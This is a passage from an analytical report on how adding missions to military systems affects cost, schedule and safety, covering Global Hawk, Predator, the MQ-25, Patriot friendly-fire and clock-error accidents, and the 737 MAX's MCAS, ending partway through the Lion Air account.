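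The dispute also exposed a weakness in the cost record. The department has historically left modifications out of its baseline comparisons, on the grounds that they add capability to a weapon that is already complete. Added missions are often modifications of this kind, so reported cost growth may understate the cost of adding a mission after delivery.

### The replies from the Pentagon and the manufacturer

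In 2004 GAO recommended that the Air Force delay buying more RQ-4Bs, except those needed for tests, until it had a new business case. The Department of Defense refused, saying that GAO had overstated the risks and that developing and testing everything in sequence would delay useful equipment by several years and raise the total cost. It also considered the advice unrealistic after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The department argued that if one of the new sensors fell behind schedule, another payload could use the extra capacity.

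Ed Walby, business development director for Global Hawk at its manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, told Mullen in *Northrop Grumman Defends Global Hawk Cost* that the requirements had grown because the Air Force wanted more capability. He also said that GAO's price of over $70 million for a basic aircraft included development costs, and that the Air Force could buy an additional aircraft for about $36 million.

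These are reasonable replies to the charge that the expansion was wasteful. A more expensive aircraft may be worth the money, and auditors can't determine whether it is by measuring cost growth. The Pentagon's schedule forecast, however, was too optimistic. It expected the first operational capability about five years after the program began, or around 2006. In 2009, GAO reported that the end of initial operational testing had slipped from January 2007 to October 2009.

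Global Hawk partly fits the case of adding missions to an existing system. The demonstrators were already flying in combat, but the RQ-4B was largely a new aircraft, so most of the growth took place during development. The Pentagon's stated reason was greater capability rather than savings. GAO linked the new requirements to higher costs, delays and lost capacity, but not to accidents.

### Predator's smaller steps

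In 2006, GAO contrasted Global Hawk with the Predator. The Air Force had put the Predator into production in 1997 without a normal development phase, and early aircraft had unreliable communications and poor targeting accuracy. The Air Force later added a limited ability to launch Hellfire missiles. The contractor designed a larger aircraft with more weapons, the Predator B (later the Reaper), and the Air Force managed it as a separate program with its own schedule and reviews.

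The Predator's success led commanders to ask for many more functions. In 2002 the Air Force set up a group of senior executives, Task Force Arnold, which had to approve and rank each new capability before the program could add it. On the group's advice, the Air Force changed its Predator B plan to extend production by five years and delay the first operational use by three, which left more time for the technology and design to mature.

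By January 2006, the total cost per Predator B had risen 11 percent since development began, compared with 73 percent for Global Hawk. But the Predator B had been in development for only two years, and Global Hawk for almost five. By 2009, estimated development costs had grown by 60 percent for the Predator and 97 percent for the Reaper, still far less than the 264 percent for Global Hawk. The gradual approach nevertheless looked less successful than it had three years earlier. A comparison of two programs also cannot separate the effect of the approach from other differences, such as the maturity of the sensors.

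The Air Force armed the Predator after it was already in service. GAO reports that engineers had to revise software, encryption controls, navigation sensors and flight operations to let an operator on the ground release weapons from the Predator B. In 2006 the weapons-release technology was the only technology on the aircraft that was not yet fully mature, and the remaining problems came from integrating it with the rest of the system. The Air Force expected to modify about 10 of the first 21 aircraft later, partly to install the system that manages and launches the weapons. GAO does not link the missiles to any accident or give cost as the motive for adding them.

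The missiles also changed the possible consequences of faults like those in the early Predators. An error in locating a target could lead an armed crew to hit the wrong building, whereas on a surveillance mission it results in a misleading report. This is an inference from the two missions. The Air Force had assigned a team to deal with the early problems, and GAO does not report that those problems caused a mistaken strike.

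Officials went ahead with several of these aircraft without a full analysis of alternatives. The Air Force did not prepare one comparing the new RQ-4B with existing aircraft such as the U-2 spy plane. It did not prepare one for the Predator B either, citing the urgency of the war on terrorism. The Army obtained permission to omit one for Sky Warrior, its own variant of the Predator, saying the analysis was not worth the cost and effort.

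### What joint aircraft can show

RAND's study of joint aircraft covers more programs but is less closely related to adding missions. RAND compared four joint programs, in which several services developed an aircraft together, with four single-service programs. The joint programs were the F-35 fighter, the T-6A trainer, the E-8 surveillance aircraft and the V-22, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. The single-service programs were the C-17 transport, the F/A-18E/F and F-22 fighters, and the T-45 training system.

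Nine years after full-scale development was approved, the estimated cost of developing and buying the joint aircraft had grown by an average of 65 percent, compared with 24 percent for the single-service aircraft. Both figures exclude inflation and changes in the number of aircraft. Costs grew by 40 to 97 percent in individual joint programs, while the change in single-service programs ranged from a 2 percent decrease to a 48 percent increase, so the two ranges overlapped slightly.

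A program can grow faster and still be cheaper if it starts from a low enough cost. RAND therefore calculated how much two services could save in ideal conditions, by buying equal numbers of identical aircraft. They would halve the cost of development, which is about 20 percent of the total, and save 13 percent on production, which is the other 80 percent:

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.13 = 0.204.

If two separate programs would cost 100, the joint program should therefore cost about 80. After RAND applied the average cost growth for each phase, the separate programs cost about 123 and the joint program about 131, or 6 percent more. RAND considers this close enough to call the costs equal, but the expected saving of 20 percent is gone. RAND estimates that sharing maintenance and spare parts could save at most 2.9 percent of operating and support costs, while breaking even would require 10.3 percent.

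Joint aircraft are an imperfect proxy for systems with added missions, because an aircraft used by several services may have only one mission, and one used by a single service may have several. The T-6A trains pilots for more than one service, but training is its only mission. The F/A-18E/F counts as a single-service aircraft, although the Navy uses it both to fight and to refuel other aircraft. Disagreement between services may also explain some of the extra cost of joint aircraft. In the 1960s, for example, the Navy left the joint F-111 program because it was dissatisfied with its version's weight, cost and performance. An operator that adds a mission to its own system can avoid most such disagreement.

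The joint group also included two aircraft that were unusually hard to engineer. The V-22 and one version of the F-35 can land vertically, unlike any of the single-service aircraft in the comparison. Because each group had only four programs, this difficulty alone could account for much of the difference.

RAND's findings about weight are probably more relevant to added missions. In nearly all past proposals to adapt an Air Force fighter for aircraft carriers, the stronger structure and landing gear added roughly 2,000 to 3,000 pounds. Better cooperation between the services would not have made these parts lighter. RAND recommended that the Pentagon avoid complex joint aircraft programs unless the services have identical and stable requirements.

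### From strike drone to tanker

The Navy's carrier drone program, by contrast, lost a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) traces the program to 1999, when the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began developing a combat drone for several missions. This work led to UCLASS, a surveillance and strike program whose requirements the Department of Defense approved in 2011 and revised in 2013. In 2016 the Navy replaced UCLASS with the MQ-25, a refuelling aircraft.

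The Navy wanted a tanker because its F/A-18E/F fighters had been doing the refuelling, which strained the aircraft and kept them from combat missions. It was paying for a second system to take an extra mission away from the first. In April 2026 the Department of Defense estimated the total cost of developing and buying the MQ-25 tanker at $19.4 billion, or $255.8 million per aircraft. The Congressional Research Service does not compare this with the cost of continuing to use the fighters, but planners can easily overlook this kind of strain on existing aircraft when they add a mission.

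Dropping the strike mission did not keep the program on schedule. The first developmental aircraft flew in April 2026, about five years later than originally planned, and the MQ-25 may not be ready for operations until 2029 instead of 2025. The department blamed technical risk in production, changes to the production schedule and a labour strike. There is no way to know whether UCLASS would have been delayed even longer.

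The Navy also approved initial production in May 2026, a month after that first flight, although it expects to continue flight tests until the end of fiscal year 2029. The Pentagon's inspector general had warned about this overlap in 2023. The Navy responded that the aircraft was important, and that it had updated its risk assessment and delayed some program decisions. Production can therefore begin before testing ends even after a program has narrowed its goals, so the added missions did not necessarily cause the similar overlap in the Global Hawk program.

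The MQ-25 already has a surveillance mission besides refuelling, and it may also be given others. In August 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed attack and electronic warfare as possible missions that Congress might ask about, but it removed that question from the 2026 version.

The Navy faces the same choice with drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed ones and take over some of their tasks. In *Strategic Acquisition Framework for Manned-Unmanned Teaming in Naval Aviation*, Giba and Forbes (2025) recommend more single-role drones that are cheap enough to risk losing. They argue that the Pentagon has tended to combine several technical challenges in one system for many missions, and they attribute the change of course on UCLASS to overambitious goals and poor scoping. Their student thesis relies on public sources, and its advice on single-role drones is a judgement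 rather than a test result. The Predator also started with one role, so requirements that limit a wingman to one role will last only if someone has the authority to refuse later additions, as Task Force Arnold did.

### When requirements are fixed too early

Fixing requirements at the start, as the experience with Global Hawk might suggest, can also cause problems. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a public summary of a classified report from March 2025, describes how the Navy fully defined the requirements for a large uncrewed ship and an extra-large uncrewed submarine early in their development. According to GAO, this approach led to long development times, made the vehicles less relevant by delivery and prevented them from adapting to new needs.

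GAO recommends that the Navy work in cycles, as leading companies do. In each cycle, engineers design and test a version, get feedback from users, and revise the requirements according to what has worked. In its 2004 reply to GAO, the Department of Defense defended Global Hawk in similar terms, as a "spiral" process that would add capability over time. But the Air Force had committed to a larger aircraft before its sensors were mature, whereas GAO favours a successful demonstration before the next commitment.

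The two findings are therefore compatible, but GAO's 2026 review is mainly about the speed and efficiency of development. Frequent changes could improve safety by exposing problems while they are small, or reduce it if each cycle tests only the newest function. The effect depends partly on the rules for retesting after a change.

Unstable leadership can also make requirements drift. Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026) reports that turnover among senior officials had made the Navy's objectives for robotic systems less clear over the past decade. In late 2025 the Navy put the acquisition of these systems under one executive, which GAO says may address some of its recommendations. GAO's *National Defense*, a list of open recommendations, also recommends that the Air Force ensure that managers of groups of programs can set priorities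 among them. Such a manager could compare adding a mission to an existing system with using a separate one, whereas the manager of a single program has less reason to suggest that another program do the job.

### Modular design and separate software

Modular design could make later additions easier. In an open-systems design, parts connect through agreed interfaces, so an operator can replace a sensor or program without redesigning the rest of the system. GAO recommended this approach for new drones in 2009, and Mullen describes Northrop Grumman's plans for "plug and play" sensors on later Global Hawks. An operator that can change equipment between flights can also carry only the equipment for that day's mission, so less equipment has to share the aircraft's limited weight and power.

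However, a standard connector does not increase the power supply or the weight an aircraft can lift. The RQ-4B's signals intelligence payload weighed more than the designers had allowed for, and GAO reported that an aircraft carrying it would have no capacity for future growth. The radar for the Navy's maritime version was a proven design, but engineers had to change its shape to fit the airframe.

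Software adds almost no weight, so these limits apply less to autonomy software that the military buys separately from the vehicle. The military could replace a poor program without replacing the aircraft, or use one good program in several kinds of vehicle. GAO partly supports this reasoning. It criticises the Navy for organising investment around individual vehicles, because sensors, control systems and AI software are often useful in many of them. But new software still needs processor time, and it may depend on assumptions about the vehicle that hold for one model and not for another. A fault in a shared program could also affect every vehicle that uses it.

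Boeing is the main contractor for the MQ-25 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin is the main contractor for the software of its control station. The Navy is responsible for integrating them with each other and with the ship, and may later use the same control station for other drones. Buying the two separately gives the Navy more choice of suppliers, but it also makes the Navy responsible for finding the interactions between their products. The written contracts between system parts that Pinto and colleagues describe could help if they cover processor time, communications and the operators' attention as well as data formats.

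The evidence on modular drones covers plans more than results. In a later note on the web page for *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), GAO marked the open-systems recommendation as implemented, partly because the Navy was planning an open design for UCLASS, which it dropped in 2016. GAO closed another recommendation as not implemented, noting progress on common ground control stations but not necessarily on common aircraft or payloads. Neither note includes figures on whether modular systems have fewer failures after a change of mission.

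### How requirements creep could affect safety

The audits document several conditions that could make an accident more likely, but do not connect them to an accident. The table lists the auditors' findings separately from the inferences a reader would have to make.

| Possible route to harm | What the auditors documented | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight and power margin | The RQ-4B was 5,500 pounds heavier than the RQ-4A with the same engine. Its expected time at 60,000 feet fell from 14 hours to 4. | Flying lower for longer leaves the aircraft more exposed to weapons or bad weather. |
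| Less testing | By July 2004 testers had completed about 10 percent of the flight test points required in Global Hawk's first test phase, which was due to end that September. | The missing tests would have found a dangerous fault. |
| Deferred functions | The Air Force postponed a defensive system for Global Hawk and might drop it because of weight limits. It also delayed work to show that the aircraft could operate in extreme temperatures. | An aircraft would be lost that the postponed work would have saved. |
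| Old faults with new consequences | Early Predators had poor targeting accuracy, and the Air Force later armed the Predator. | A similar fault would cause a mistaken strike. |

The defensive system has the best-documented connection to an added mission. GAO reports that the advanced sensors had brought the RQ-4B to or near its weight limit, which could force the Air Force to abandon protective equipment its users wanted. GAO also reports an opposite effect, that commanders might hesitate to send the aircraft into dangerous areas because it had become expensive and few in number.

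The connection through testing is weaker. Test officials blamed late deliveries, a lack of resources, other priorities, unexpected problems and the use of aircraft in the wars, and the tests were mainly preparation for an assessment of the smaller RQ-4A. That assessment later found communication failures and problems with data delivery to users and with engine performance at high altitude. GAO does not report more engine trouble in the RQ-4B, though it would be plausible because that aircraft is heavier and has the same engine.

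By November 2004, accidents had destroyed three of the seven Global Hawk demonstrators. The demonstrators had the original, smaller design, so the RQ-4B's extra weight cannot explain the losses. GAO does not give the causes. The whole fleet had flown just over 8,000 hours by early 2006, too few to usefully compare the models' accident rates.

The Predator would be a better subject for such a comparison, since the fleet had flown 120,000 hours by then. An analyst could compare accidents per flight hour before and after the Air Force added missiles. But the fleet also grew and took on much more combat flying in the same years, and crews gained experience. The combat flying could have raised the accident rate regardless of the missiles, while the crews' experience could have offset any new danger the missiles created. The comparison would also miss the most serious new failure, a strike on the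 wrong target, because the aircraft can return from it undamaged.

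## Accident reports on the Patriot air defence system

Researchers can study the Patriot, unlike the drone programs, by starting from accidents and tracing their causes. Investigators have examined three fatal failures, all after the Army added missile defence to the system's original job of shooting down aircraft. In 1991 a battery failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen.

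### Why the Army upgraded Patriot

*The Patriot Air Defense System* (Hildreth and Zinsmeister, 1991) traces Patriot's design to 1963, when the Army wanted a weapon against both aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger dropped the missile requirement to save money. According to an Army history also titled *The Patriot Air Defense System*, Patriot could shoot down only aircraft when the Army issued it to units in Europe in 1985.

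The requirement returned because the Army worried about Patriot's own survival. In the late 1970s a panel of Pentagon advisers found the system vulnerable to saturation attacks and to anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. By the mid-1980s the Army also feared that accurate Soviet ballistic missiles would destroy its batteries in Europe. Engineers therefore modified Patriot to defend itself, which also gave limited protection to anything nearby.

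The first upgrade, PAC-1, changed the software so that the system could track ballistic missiles. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1995) dates PAC-1 to July 1988. PAC-2 then gave the interceptor a faster fuse and a warhead with larger fragments, so that it could destroy an incoming warhead rather than just knock it off course.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Army had only three PAC-2 interceptors, and Patriot could not engage the Al-Hussein, Iraq's extended-range version of the Scud. According to *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, the Al-Hussein flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second. Patriot's engineers had prepared for Soviet missiles that flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second. The Army and its contractors changed the software in less than a week, in time for the first units sent to the Gulf.

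The main documented reason for upgrading Patriot instead of buying a separate system was speed. The Senate Armed Services Committee supported the upgrade because the Army could field it soon. The House committee preferred more advanced technology from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence program. In 1984 the committees agreed to make the Army responsible for the near-term solution and the Initiative responsible for the long-term one. When the United States prepared for war in 1990, it still had no system designed specifically for missile defence (Lang, 2011, *PAC-3*).

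Cost was clearly the motive for the 1974 cut, and it mattered again when the Army dropped its plan for a new interceptor. Defense News' *US Army quits plan for next-gen Patriot missile replacement* (2024) quotes an official who called the plan "a very expensive endeavor" and said the Army would continue to upgrade the current interceptor. Upgrading an existing system can also reduce oversight. GAO found in 2016 that the Army expected a set of Patriot upgrades to cost enough to qualify as a major program but made them part of the existing Patriot program, so certain oversight mechanisms did not apply.

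### How the clock error led to the Dhahran attack

During the Gulf War, the Army generally kept Patriot batteries in permanent positions to protect cities, ports and air bases from Scuds. By 25 February 1991, Alpha Battery at Dhahran Air Base in Saudi Arabia had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam for objects. If one looks like a Scud, the computer uses its speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The computer then marks out an area, called the *range gate*, around that point. From then on, the system processes only what the radar detects inside the gate.

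The computer's clock counted the time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second. The program converted this count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, but the registers used for calculations held only 24 bits. Skeel calculates in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that cutting off the remaining digits made the time too short by about one part in a million.

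That is negligible just after start-up, but the error grows with the number on the clock. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, it came to about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. The radar looked in the wrong place, the system could not track the missile, and Alpha Battery did not fire. GAO calculated the shift for different running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
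|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours.

### Would the error have mattered in the original job?

An aircraft at Mach 2 covers about 670 metres per second. If a battery had been running for three hours, the same clock error would be about 0.0103 seconds, and the gate would shift by

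670 × 0.0103 ≈ 7 metres,

or roughly a hundredth of the 687 metres at Dhahran. The longer running time accounts for most of the difference. Alpha Battery had run for about 33 times as long as three hours, while the missile speed implied by GAO's table, about 2,000 metres per second, is only three times that of the aircraft. A battery that watched for aircraft for 100 hours would have had a shift of about 230 metres. The new targets were therefore less of a problem than the new working hours, which came with the job of guarding fixed sites against missiles.

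This comparison assumes that the original software had the same fault, and Skeel gives good reasons to doubt it. To predict where a missile will be, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the total time since start-up. If both clock readings are too low by one part in a million, the difference between them is too low by the same proportion. For pulses one second apart, the gate would be off by about 2 millimetres, no matter how long the computer had been running.

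According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling after programmers modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles. They wrote a more accurate routine for converting the time but did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the result contained the full accumulated error.

Skeel's arithmetic matches GAO's table to four decimal places. Skeel also explains why a small proportional error in the clock affected tracking, which GAO does not. GAO confirms that the Army modified the software repeatedly for the war, but it does not mention the incomplete change that Skeel describes, and Skeel does not name his source for it. The drift shows that the program must have treated the two times differently, but only Skeel's account links that difference to the anti-missile modifications.

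If he is right, the 7-metre figure is only illustrative. The unmodified Patriot would have had almost no error after three hours, or even after 100, because programmers introduced the fault while adapting the system to its new mission. A change impact analysis, which works out what else a change affects, should have found the places they missed.

### What the Army knew before the attack

Hildreth and Zinsmeister report that, according to the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, the upgraded Patriot succeeded in all 17 test interceptions between 1986 and January 1991. But such a test can reveal a growing clock error only if the computer has already been running for many hours.

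The Army also had little data from the field. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours.

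Because the shift is proportional to running time, Army officials could have calculated from those data that it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours, but they did not. They thought the Israeli case was atypical because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. But they confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February.

On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how many hours that meant. Alpha Battery must have begun its last run around that date or earlier. Restarting the computer would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

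GAO reports that the Army attributed the software's delay to wartime transport. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts more weight on the distance between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. It argues that specialists knew about the fault and had a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. It presents this as a weakness in how the military buys software. This account is compatible with blaming the added mission, because a new mission is a common reason for crews to use a system in ways its developers did not expect.

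It is harder to argue that the soldiers would have lived if the Army had never added the mission, because a Patriot that could only shoot down aircraft would not have stopped the Scud either. The relevant comparison is with a correctly modified Patriot or a purpose-built system, and even these might have missed. Davis found that the Army's evidence did not support its claim of a 70 percent success rate against Scuds. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that a congressional inquiry put the rate below 9 percent.

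### How crews came to trust the automation

Missile defence also changed what Patriot's operators did. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

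Early studies that Hawley took part in suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use that mode. But a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to control every step of the engagement. In 1991 Israeli crews operated Patriot manually, and Hildreth and Zinsmeister report that the resulting delays may have caused a few interceptors to hit Scuds near the ground or follow them into the ground.

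American crews used the automatic mode against Scuds. In Hawley's view, its apparent success made the Army complacent. The Army kept using the mode after the war while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the officials responsible for the system and its training.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, Hawley (2007) writes that "technology and mission expansion" turned operators into supervisors of an automatic system. Training and procedures did not change to match. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but developers did not fully correct this, and crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested that assumption.

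Hawley makes the most direct argument that the added mission contributed to the losses of 2003. He wrote after the losses and had an interest in showing that his earlier warning was correct. But the Army's board of inquiry also criticised the crews' training, which it said emphasised "rote drills" over judgement.

### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) recounts that a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and killed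 both men aboard the Tornado.

Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft partly by its flight path. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many models from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found several other contributory factors:

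- The rules of engagement were not strict enough to keep a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given it little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the other aircraft in the area.
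- Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. A reply from this system would have prevented the attack.
- Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries into account when they set the aircraft's return route, and the instructions for flying without working identification were misleading.

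The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, which might be enough to call headquarters, but Hawley's 2007 review gives less than ten seconds. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

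### The American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This delay was meant to give people time for a second look.

In early April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley's 2017 account, investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that uses its own radar to find a target and then collides with it. They shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley believes they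 found the aircraft because there was no missile to find.

This accident resulted from a feature interaction. Because of the automatic mode and a precaution that commanders had added after the first accident, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

Two experts interviewed by MIT Technology Review suggested that the radars of nearby batteries had interfered with each other, and one said that the Army had never planned to operate so many so close together. Earlier testing could hardly have revealed such a problem. *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, by the Pentagon's test office, reports that testers had only one suitable simulator for the upgraded Patriot's initial operational tests, so they could test only one battery at a time. The office recommended further tests in exercises with many types of aircraft and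 sensors.

### Did combining the missions cause the deaths?

The Ministry of Defence's report on the Tornado shootdown mentions that the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles, but does not list this as a contributory factor or criticise the US Army for giving one system two missions.

In the 2003 war, Patriot crews were assigned to defend against ballistic missiles but not aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Patriot could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A system built only for missile defence might have made the same mistakes if it had used the same automatic logic in such crowded skies.

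The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, one for every 20,500 sorties, but these made up 18 percent of American units' 11 engagements. Even a very low error rate can be unacceptable when friendly aircraft so greatly outnumber real targets.

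Two of the board's main criticisms have little to do with the number of missions. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft. A battery that defended only against aircraft would need reliable identification at least as much as one that also defended against missiles. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, said joint tests had revealed communications problems in identifying friendly aircraft by the early 1990s.

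The added mission probably contributed more to the loss of the F/A-18 than to that of the Tornado. Batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles shot down the F/A-18 while responding to a false ballistic missile. The Tornado's crew died because the computer mistook their aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which threatens any air defence radar, even one with no missile defence mission. The added mission is linked to the Tornado's loss through the Patriot crew's training to trust the system, and the evidence for that link is largely Hawley's history of how the training developed.

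The successes of missile defence must also be weighed against the risks of combining it with other missions. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Patriot was already in service when missile defence was added, but the available accounts do not show that it was added to save money.

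### Changes after 2003

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific permission before every launch, even in self-defence. This reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask for it. The rule effectively ended Patriot's role in the war, though Iraq fired no more missiles that would have tested the rule.

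The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Coyle told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more control without slowing the system much. Hawley is less optimistic, because people are bad at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment.

The Army revised the software and planned a new coordination centre to give commanders a better view of the airspace. In the 2006 test of these changes, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still frequent, and Hawley's team found that the crews had not received adequate training. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in Army tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

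## Accident reports on the Boeing 737 MAX and Uber's test car

The Army gave Patriot its second mission after the system had entered service, whereas Boeing extended a control function on its 737 MAX airliner while it was still developing the aircraft. Two MAX aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. The automated function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. MCAS is not an independent agent. It takes its commands from a table of values in the flight control computer, but it acts without a pilot's approval.

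### From fast turns to slow flight

The MAX is the fourth generation of the Boeing 737, which US regulators first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, and Boeing mounted them in a different position. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.

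After the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that Boeing first needed MCAS for high-speed flight, particularly wind-up turns, in which a test pilot steadily tightens a turn. Without MCAS, the MAX might not have met the handling rules. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to make the control column feel heavier as the angle of attack increased. The panel had no concerns about the high-speed function when it operated without failures.

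During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in early 2016 it extended MCAS to correct this. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and the first airline began flying it that May. Boeing therefore extended the function before certification, not in service. But an earlier version of MCAS was already in use on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767, which is partly why Boeing's engineers did not consider the function new.

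### How one sensor could cause a loss of control

A stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS activation from about 0.6 degrees to as much as 2.5. At the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second, moving 0.6 degrees takes about 2.2 seconds and moving 2.5 degrees takes about 9.3. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved just over 1 degree. After the change, pilots had to stop a movement that MCAS would previously have ended before Boeing expected them to react.

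*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. The stabiliser can move the full 2.5 degrees in ten seconds.

Boeing also removed a condition for activating MCAS. The original version required both a high angle of attack and high acceleration, the kind that pushes people into their seats in a tight turn. An aircraft can stall at low speed without this acceleration, so the condition would have kept MCAS from working in its new role. But the condition had also protected against a faulty angle sensor, because MCAS could activate only if a second measurement showed that the aircraft was manoeuvring hard.

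The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them at a time and did not compare their readings. While a false reading lasted, MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected its first movement of the stabiliser. If the pilots undid only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, four activations would leave the stabiliser 4 degrees out of position.

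These features were dangerous mainly in combination. The original version would not have activated on a false reading in level flight, because the acceleration would have been too low. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the error, and pilots could probably have corrected a single 0.6-degree movement without much trouble. Without any of these protections, one faulty sensor could make the system push the nose down repeatedly.

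The pilots and MCAS also controlled different parts of the tail. The pilots' column moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabiliser, while MCAS moves the whole stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that closer scrutiny by the FAA would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. A large enough MCAS movement in effect took priority over the column, although nobody seems to have chosen this deliberately.

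### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

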